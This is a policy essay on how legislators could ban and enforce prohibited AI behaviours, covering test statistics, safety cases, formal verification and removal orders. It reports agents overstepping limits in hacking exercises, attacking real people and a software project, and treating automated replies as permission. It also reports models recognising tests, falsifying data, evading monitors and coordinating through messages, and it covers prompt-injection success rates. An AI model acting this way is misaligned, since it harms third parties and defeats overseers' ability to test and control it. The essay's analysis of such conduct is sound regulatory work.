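A list fixed in a statute will go out of date, and the EU already has this problem. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of bans in Article 5 needs changing, but the Commission cannot add a ban alone. In January 2026 there was an outcry because Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced sexualised images of real people at users' request. The ban on such images applies from eleven months after the outcry, which is quick by European standards because an amending law was already going through the legislature.

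American bills would leave more to officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary for AI Security would review the rules on developers' safety frameworks at least once a year. The Under Secretary could not change the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident, so Congress might have to pass a new law to cover a new kind of danger. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the safety rules, with scientific and technical advice from a board of experts.

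Drug law offers a model between these two. Congress wrote the first lists of controlled drugs into the statute in 1970, along with criteria for adding others. Since 1984 the Attorney General has also been able to ban a new drug temporarily, after 30 days' notice, if it poses an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban lasts two years and can be extended by one while officials decide whether to make it permanent. An AI statute could similarly name hacking and self-replication, set criteria close to the World Economic Forum's three, and let the regulator temporarily add a behaviour after a serious incident.

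A power to add behaviours to the list is open to abuse, particularly now that the president can probably dismiss whoever runs the agency. An administration could try to ban answers it dislikes by listing them as "biased". Congress could reduce that danger by limiting additions to things a system does to computers, weapons or its own controls, and reserving for itself any rules about what a system may say. Congress should also let the regulator remove behaviours from the list. If developers find a safe way for agents to copy themselves between machines, a strict ban on self-replication could obstruct ordinary software.

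## Showing compliance before release

Who carries the burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a system would break a rule. In that case, the developer can keep selling the system if the regulator must prove a violation, but must keep it off the market if developers have to prove compliance.

Chemical law in the United States shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Under a 1976 statute, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, but an appeals court threw most of it out in 1991 because the agency had not justified it well enough. Congress changed the rule for new chemicals in 2016, and manufacturers must now wait for the agency to make a finding about the risk. Drug law is even stricter, because the FDA must refuse a new drug if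 the manufacturer's tests are inadequate to show that it is safe, even if nobody has evidence that it is dangerous.

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum five months after his first testimony, Russell again put the burden on developers and asked for proofs that a system would not cross his red lines. A developer might offer test statistics, a reasoned argument or a mathematical theorem as proof, and these support very different claims.

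### From rule to decision

Suppose the rule forbids breaking into computers. The regulator would first have to write a specification that testers can apply, setting out which machines a system may attack during a test, what counts as an attempt, and how often a system may fail. It would also have to decide whether testers examine the model alone or the finished product, which usually includes filters that block dangerous activity. Testing the product better reflects ordinary use. But filters can fail, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them, so a regulator would want results for both.

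The developer would then run the tests and put all the results in an evidence file, including unfavourable ones. If a developer tries ten versions of a test and reports only the one its model passed, that result is weak evidence of compliance. Clinical trials had the same problem, and since 2007 federal law has required companies to register many of them in a public database. An AI regulator could ask developers to register each test before running it.

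Officials would review the file and repeat some of the tests themselves, so they would need enough time with the model. Outside testers often get very little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, according to OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo could read the model's written reasoning at full testing speed on only two of those days.

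The statute must also specify what happens when officials miss their deadline. Before 1962, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Congress then required the FDA to approve each new drug explicitly, so a late review now delays the drug's release.

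An approval would cover only one version of a model. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI had extended its safety report with appendices on two related models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has many more chances to break a rule than a chatbot, even if both use the same model. By December, British officials were already testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

If changes were exempt from review, a developer could get a harmless model approved and then replace it. Medical device law has a compromise between exempting changes and reviewing them all, which might work for AI. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to get a plan for future changes approved and then make those changes without applying again. An AI developer could agree with the regulator that small updates need only an automatic rerun of the tests, while new tools, wider access to other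 computers or further training in hacking need a full review.

### How many clean tests are enough

Tests can put an upper limit on how often a system breaks a rule, but no number of tests can show that it never does.

Suppose a system breaks the rule with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the result of one trial does not affect the others. The probability that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they do all come out clean, testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that would make this probability less than 5 percent. The highest rate they cannot rule out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, that rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

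| Independent trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6 percent | 6 million |
| 20,000 | 0.015 percent | 150,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. It may even be zero, but the test cannot show that. If one trial ends in a violation, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs 4.7 million trials instead of three million to support the same claim.

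A regulator that relies on tests therefore has to choose a violation rate it will accept, even though the rules list things a system must never do. The public might tolerate a thousand cases a day of an assistant using a password it should have left alone, but would not tolerate a thousand break-ins at hospitals. The acceptable rate should depend on how much damage a violation can do, and Congress or the regulator would have to say so openly.

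Whether a developer could afford three million trials depends on the task. Short conversations are cheap, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong and cost far more to test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, published results from a hacking exercise on a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

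Engineers ran into this limit long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked at aircraft software that should fail less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody could test one machine for long enough, and running many machines at once would not shorten the test to a practical length. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini allowed the tester to combine test results with earlier beliefs about the program, but this helped surprisingly little. If the tester starts with no real opinion of the program, a long period without failure gives only about an even chance that the program will run for the same length of time again without failing.

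AI developers could reach three million short trials more easily than aircraft engineers because models are easy to copy. But a general-purpose model has to deal with whatever its users ask, while flight software does a fixed job in conditions that engineers can describe.

### When trials are not independent

The rule of three works only if the trials are like a random sample of future use. Hostile users break this assumption by looking for the rare request that makes a system fail, and once one of them finds it, others can copy it. After that, the violation rate depends on how many people want a violation, which testing three million ordinary requests does not measure.

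Repeated attempts alone make an attack much more likely to succeed. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks on AI systems, tested whether hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page could redirect Astra. OpenAI reports that, with 15 attempts at each scenario, the attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for producing prompts that work generally against even the best-defended systems. Developers can add known attacks to their tests, but they will still face new ones.

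Conditions also change between testing and use. A customer may connect a model to new tools, give it an impossible task, or word an instruction carelessly. In one of AISI's tests of Astra, clearer wording about the limits of the task cut the violation rate from 12 percent to 0.4 percent. A developer therefore cannot measure a model's violation rate in one situation and assume it holds in all others.

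### What government testers found

The clearest government evidence on prohibited behaviour comes from two AISI tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July, using seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents left the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

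Models went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs overall, but the rate differed greatly between them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3 percent). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI had deliberately made the test permissive by giving the agents internet access to download tools and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though other agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Customers do not use the models under these conditions, so the figures do not measure the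 rate customers would experience, but they do show that the models' training was not enough to keep them within bounds once the filters were off.

The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages for other agents on the same task, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A regulator that treated the 122 runs as separate trials would miscalculate the uncertainty.

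For its September test, AISI built a simulation based on such incidents. Other AI models generated the responses to everything the tested model did, so the tested model could not reach any real system. The filters were again off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A rule based on the consent of whoever controls the target would count these attacks as violations, because the owner had not agreed to them.

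OpenAI gives earlier figures from AISI's work on the same model. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first rate, 12 percent, is less than half the later 29.2 percent. AISI may have changed the scenarios or counted different actions as violations. A regulator would have to set the scenarios and define a violation before the tests, or the developer and the government could each choose the count that suited them.

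AISI found that Astra went outside its authorised scope more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI concluded the opposite from its own tests. In one test, OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking problems along with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 percent of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra ignored warnings and access restrictions less often. Both sets of results may be correct, since they come from different situations. But an agency that reviewed only OpenAI's tests would have approved Astra as an improvement and missed the problem AISI found.

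OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and published the 60-in-499 result the same day. No federal law required it to wait. Under a strict pre-market duty, that result would have been enough for the regulator to refuse the bare model. OpenAI could have replied that customers receive a product with filters and monitoring, and AISI accepts that the standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The decision would then have depended on tests of the safeguards.

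### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 American authorities found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model can learn to distinguish a test from ordinary work without anyone intending it, because artificial scenarios often contain clues.

OpenAI looked for signs of this by replaying 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, with another model imitating the computer systems involved. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo found much higher rates in its own scenarios, from 41.1 to 50.6 percent depending on how much Astra was allowed to reason. Astra behaved well in some of Apollo's tests, falsifying data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, whereas GPT-5.6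 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given how often it recognised the tests and how little time Apollo had.

OpenAI partly addressed this problem by leaving out every case in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still produced about 57 percent fewer serious violations than its predecessor. But this check misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so, and the same report found that Astra had become better at controlling its written reasoning and could do more without it. The measured rates may therefore be too low.

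More realistic tests would help. In OpenAI's replay, a model that had to tell the original record from the simulated one picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the simulation was fairly convincing. An automated monitor still flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times in the replay, about once in 1,600 tasks. Some of the examples, such as getting round an application's access controls without the user's approval, come close to what a hacking rule would forbid. OpenAI warns that its internal coding work differs from what customers do, but a regulator that required fewer than one violation in a million would want an explanation for each of the 34.

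A model can also mistake a real target for a simulated one. After the July incident, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its progress and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the model attacked just as often, and justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent.

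Testers have sometimes caused the confusion themselves. Anthropic found four other incidents in which its models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A developer cannot dismiss a violation in a simulation by saying the model knew nobody would be hurt, because a model may believe this mistakenly.

Some researchers doubt that tests of this kind are scientific enough to support legal decisions. A July 2025 report from AISI itself criticised research on scheming, meaning AI that secretly works against its developers, for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. It compared the research to 1970s studies that overstated apes' ability to use sign language. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a well-known example, in which Anthropic's researchers got a model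 to threaten blackmail by closing off its other options one by one. The researchers defended the method as a way to learn what a model might do under pressure.

Testing a model repeatedly until it breaks a rule is fairly defensible when the ban applies no matter what a user asks, since hostile users will also keep trying until something works. But a violation found this way shows only that the model can be made to break the rule, not how often it will. AISI's September test is a considerable improvement because it compared three models in the same situation and changed the instructions to see what difference they made, which answers much of the complaint about control conditions.

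### Safety cases

If tests alone cannot show compliance, a developer could combine them with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum suggested that an AI regulator could require one before certifying a system. Unlike a test score, a safety case has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, and it lists the assumptions the claim depends on.

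*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues, distinguishes four arguments a developer might make about a dangerous behaviour: the system is unable to do it; outside controls would stop it; the system can be trusted not to do it even though it could; or a trustworthy AI adviser judges the system safe. A regulator can make little use of the last argument until someone has shown that the adviser deserves trust.

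The easiest argument to check is that a model is unable to do what the rules prohibit, and in 2024 AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking. The argument no longer works for the leading models. AISI spent five months building its simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in all 12 attempts. The model broke no rule, because AISI owned the network and had told it to attack. The test was also easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network, some of its standard protections were off, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, a developer can no longer argue that such a model lacks the skill to break into a well-protected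 company.

A developer of such a model must therefore rely on controls, trust or both. Controls include filters, isolation from other computers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI monitors Astra in this way whenever it uses tools. The company found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to try, and that the model's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. An honest safety case would have to include these findings, and the reviewer would have to decide how far to rely on the monitors. An argument from trust depends heavily on tests of conduct, which again raises the problem of models that recognise tests.

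A safety case could also cover training, before there is a finished model to test. A model can gain new abilities during training and may already have access to tools, so a developer could make the case before starting a large training run and update it at agreed points. OpenAI says that in August 2026 it restarted a large run it had paused, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The company made that decision itself. If the law had required a safety case, it would have had to persuade someone with no stake in the model.

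Safety cases have failed badly before. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and they treated the document as paperwork to complete. Haddon-Cave suggested calling such documents "risk cases" to encourage their writers to look for dangers. An AI developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model will be at least as tempted to argue backwards from the conclusion it wants. Reviewers should have their own access to the model, and should be required to try to refute the case and to publish their reasons if they accept it.

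### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including ones that no tester would think of. The World Economic Forum article calls it the gold standard for software. Its best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of code did what the specification required. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years.

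Supporters think AI will make this take much less work. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), propose that AI systems write both programs and the proofs that the programs are safe. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a short, simple program can check it, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Russell and Bengio set out a broader plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The plan requires a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that produces a proof or another guarantee that the AI meets the specification. If the model of the world is uncertain, the guarantee may be a probability.

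Nobody has come close to proving that a frontier model will never engage in a prohibited behaviour. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved some properties of neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They showed, for example, that a network would never give certain advice when another aircraft was in a certain position. Each network had 300 hidden units, which are small calculating elements, and took a handful of numbers as input. Later methods handle larger networks, but a language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody knows how to express "breaks into a computer" in terms of them.

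That second problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. Under the draft rule on hacking, an attack is lawful if the person entitled to control the target has agreed to it. Whether somebody has agreed, and whether they were entitled to, are facts about people and contracts. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model of the world behind it. In his view, models of people, organisms and whole societies are far from complete. He also doubts that AI will supply the missing models soon, because much of the work is measuring the world.

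Proofs are more promising for the systems around a model. An engineer might prove that an isolated test environment sends no messages to any address outside an approved list, whatever model runs inside it and however cleverly that model behaves. The developer would then not need to repeat the proof after every model update. But the proof would hold only while the real equipment matched its assumptions, and a wrong setting or a processor flaw could break them. It would also have made no difference in AISI's July test, because AISI had given the agents internet access and they never broke out of their isolated environment.

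Congress is unlikely to keep every frontier model off the market until developers can supply the proofs Russell asked for. A more workable rule would require formal proof of the barriers around a model where possible, many tests that the government can repeat and vary, and a safety case that explains why the proof and tests together are enough. The regulator would still accept some risk of a violation, so it would need a way to act quickly when one occurred.

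## How a removal order would work

According to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, Russell told senators that systems that break the rules "must be recalled from the market", whether they defame somebody or help terrorists build a biological weapon. A regulator would first have to establish what had happened and who was at fault, and a recall would often be needlessly drastic. Federal agencies already recall cars, ground aircraft and suspend drugs. The FRONTIER Act would add an emergency procedure for frontier models, but only for catastrophic risks.

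### How a violation comes to light

Tracing a break-in to a model can take a week or more. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts date the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A victim can see that somebody has broken in, but usually only the developer has a record of what its model was doing at the time. A regulator would therefore need developers to keep those records and search them when a victim asks.

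The 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident under the FRONTIER Act starts when the developer has good grounds to believe that one has occurred. In the Hugging Face case, that was probably a week after the attack ended. If an incident threatens death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police within 24 hours of discovering it. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially, but the Under Secretary would have to read only the reports from developers and could leave a victim's complaint unread. An employee could also use the public channel, but unlike California's law, the bill would not protect her if her employer dismissed her for it.

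Users in Europe have stronger rights. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can complain about a banned system to the authorities, in some cases through a dedicated tool, or go straight to court.

Automatic monitoring would be faster than any of these channels. The World Economic Forum article suggests using monitors that detect a violation as it happens and trigger a shutdown. This makes sense for stopping a single agent, but a false alarm should not cut off every customer of a model. Monitors may also be getting less reliable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

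### One event or a rate

Car law offers a precedent for deciding how many failures are enough. In 1975 a federal appeals court heard a case about General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels broke, often after owners had overloaded the trucks with camper bodies. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if a "significant number" of failures occur in normal operation. Whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the rate for comparable parts, and how much the part matters to safety.

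An AI regulator could treat violations in the same way. An assistant that uses a colleague's password to fetch an invoice has broken the hacking rule, but the regulator could reasonably wait to see how often this happens. One confirmed break-in to a hospital's computer systems should justify at least a temporary restriction.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of waiting for a second event. After the first crash killed 189 people in October 2018, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

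An AI system's violation rate is hard to estimate because the regulator sees only some of the violations. If victims notice one break-in in ten, five reports suggest about 50 break-ins. The regulator also needs to know how often customers used the system, and only the developer has that figure.

Replaying the situation just before a violation can help show whether the violation was a fluke. Mythos 5 attacked again in most of Anthropic's replays, so its original attack is unlikely to have been one. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because even one attack in 10,000 such situations could mean many attacks if millions of people use the model.

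### The system or the user

General Motors argued that owners had abused its trucks, but the court counted failures from abuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. European law now has a similar rule for AI. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the ban on sexual images, which took effect on 2 December, if its system is intended to make them. A provider also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images without significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

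Under the same test for hacking, a criminal who downloads a model and retrains it to remove its refusals would be at fault. Someone who copies a well-known prompt from an internet forum has not modified the model, so the provider would be responsible if it had not dealt with that prompt. William Fry doubts that a provider's terms of use alone would be an adequate defence.

The European test is more lenient than Russell's rule. Safeguards are adequate if they reflect the state of the art and make violations sufficiently unlikely, so a system that occasionally fails can stay on sale. Russell's rule might leave nothing on the market, since AISI has found prompts that defeat even the best-defended systems. But the European test also gives the industry some influence over the standard, because the state of the art depends on what leading companies choose to do.

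Sometimes the fault lies with a company that built a product on another developer's model. If an email assistant gives a model access to accounts that the assistant's users do not control, the regulator should remove the assistant. The model is a more likely cause if several unrelated products show the same behaviour. The World Economic Forum article calls for developers, deployers and users to share responsibility. That is fair when a court divides damages, but a removal order has to name a product.

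### Fix, restriction, suspension or withdrawal

A fix leaves the system on sale while the developer changes it. This works when engineers understand the cause, such as a filter that a recent update switched off by mistake. It is less convincing when the developer retrains the model and hopes the behaviour has gone.

A restriction removes one function of a system or ends one group of customers' access to it. If a model attacks computers only when it has certain tools, the regulator can take away the tools and leave the chatbot available. The FRONTIER Act allows such orders, which could apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, or only while a named safeguard was missing.

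A suspension takes the whole system off sale while the developer looks for the cause. It suits a serious violation that nobody can yet explain. The developer of a hosted model can often return customers to an older version without the problem, which makes suspension less disruptive. Withdrawal has no end date, and the regulator should reserve it for developers who cannot correct the fault or who concealed it.

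Ted Lieu's rival bill focuses on the drastic end of this range. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems the department considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business executives, has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

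### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending and large enough to meet the bill's thresholds for casualties or damage, so a proven break-in would not be enough. To use this power after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the Secretary would have to explain why a much worse one was likely to follow.

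The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary view that the risk exists. The developer must first have notice, a chance to correct the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance to correct the problem soon afterwards. The steps then follow a tight schedule:

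| Days after the developer receives the provisional order | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Latest date for a decision, if the developer applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, if it has not already done so |
| Up to 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

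The provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision, if that comes sooner. A developer that applied on day 1 would have a decision by day 31, and the Secretary would have until day 38 to issue a final order. If the Secretary had not decided the case by day 45, the model could go back on sale, because the Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the case. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

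A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with the facts and reasons behind it. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. If the developer could remove the danger by making a change, the order must describe that change. The Secretary may still suspend a model that no one knows how to correct. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met the stated conditions or the risk is no longer imminent.

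A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation can bring up to ten years in prison. The order can also cover the developer's internal use of the suspended model and models derived from it.

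### Who has to prove what

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) puts the burden of proof on the provider instead. Who bears the burden can determine whether a model returns to the market.

Suppose a model breaks into a power company's network. The developer retrains it and reruns the situation 3,000 times without another attack. By the rule of three, the developer can then say with 95 percent confidence that the attack rate is no higher than one in 1,000. If the required standard were one in a million, the developer would have failed to prove compliance, and the model would stay off the market under Russell's rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would need evidence that a catastrophe was still imminent. That would be harder to argue after 3,000 clean runs, so the model would probably go back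 on sale.

The developer also controls most of the evidence. Section 8 itself gives the Secretary no power to demand logs or test a model, so the case would rest largely on incident reports and, for the very largest developers, the private assessors' findings. Congress could correct this by letting the Secretary treat a refusal to provide records as evidence against the developer.

The government's burden of proof may be lighter than it sounds, since the bill does not define "adequate evidence" and the court may overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Even so, the government must prove its case again at each renewal, while the developer can simply wait. It would be better for the government to have to prove that the violation happened and that the system was at fault, and for the developer then to have to prove that it had corrected the problem. This would protect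 developers from orders based on suspicion and give them a reason to find the cause quickly.

### Cars, aircraft, drugs and algorithms

The closest precedent for a software fix is Tesla's recall of December 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had spent more than two years investigating crashes in which drivers relied too much on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and reviewed 956 of them. Tesla disagreed with the agency's conclusions but agreed to recall just over two million cars. The company sent the cars a software update with more warnings to drivers, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

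An AI company could update a hosted model even faster, but the Tesla case also shows why someone has to check that an update works. In April 2024 the agency opened a new investigation into whether Tesla's update had worked, after 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. The agency also noted that owners had to switch on part of the remedy and could easily switch it off.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had already done so. Airlines worldwide had 387 of the aircraft. The FAA kept them grounded for 20 months, until it had approved new software and training, so Boeing in effect had to prove that its correction worked. Grounding every aircraft made sense because they all had the same flaw, as all copies of an AI model do. But investigators could trace the crashes to flight-control software that relied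 on a single sensor. AI developers usually cannot identify the part of a model that caused an attack, so a rule that required them to do so before the model could return to the market might keep it off permanently.

Drug law contains a power similar to the one in the FRONTIER Act. The cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA can suspend a drug that poses an "imminent hazard", but apparently this power has been used only once. In July 1977 Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. His department estimated that the drug killed between one in 8,000 and one in 500 patients a year. Doctors who wanted to keep prescribing it sued, but a federal judge refused to block the order and accepted that a hazard can be imminent without being a sudden crisis. The Secretary of Commerce could cite this case to defend an order against a model that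 had not yet caused a disaster. However, an emergency power that is so rarely used may do little to deter companies.

The FTC can go further and make a company destroy an algorithm. In a December 2023 settlement, it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and required it to delete the system's pictures and any algorithms it had developed from them. Rite Aid had used the system to look for suspected shoplifters and had wrongly flagged thousands of customers. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for one person's picture, in over 130 shops. The order came more than three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020, too late to help the people the system had misidentified.

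Deletion suits an algorithm that a company built from data it should not have had. It would be a poor first response to a frontier model that attacked a computer, because investigators would lose the best evidence of what went wrong. A regulator could instead order the developer to stop using the model but keep a secure copy for investigators to test.

### The European Union's powers

The EU is the only one of these authorities with an explicit power to remove general-purpose models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also disables or takes back what customers already have. The two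 differ little for a hosted model, because customers never have a copy.

Under the law, the Commission can first demand information, then evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, and then ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law calls this last step a "request", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. For a company with $70 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would reach that amount after 210 days of noncompliance.

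The Commission took the first step within a month of gaining its powers. It sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some questions concerned safety and security, and the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. On 11 September a spokesman reminded AI companies that "in extreme cases" the Commission could recall their models. It had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

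The later steps are still untested. In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter, three advocacy groups, joined by Russell, urged European leaders to be ready to remove systems from the market and impose fines. They also warned that the strictest duties rely on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs staff who can check them.

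### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away a company's property without due process of law, which normally means a hearing first. Courts make an exception for emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago law that let inspectors seize rotten food before any hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed regulators to suspend a bank official who faced criminal charges, even though he might wait 90 days for a decision. The FRONTIER Act's schedule of about 40 days is shorter.

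One weakness of the procedure is that the Secretary issues the provisional order, can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision. Courts generally allow an agency to investigate and judge the same case, but a company has good reason to doubt that officials will overrule themselves. Another weakness is that courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except for certain constitutional claims. A successor may replace a frontier model within months, so 45 days off the market can take up a good part of the time its developer has to sell it. Congress could let a judge review the evidence within ten days while leaving the order in force, which would add a neutral check without putting the public at risk.

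### Free speech

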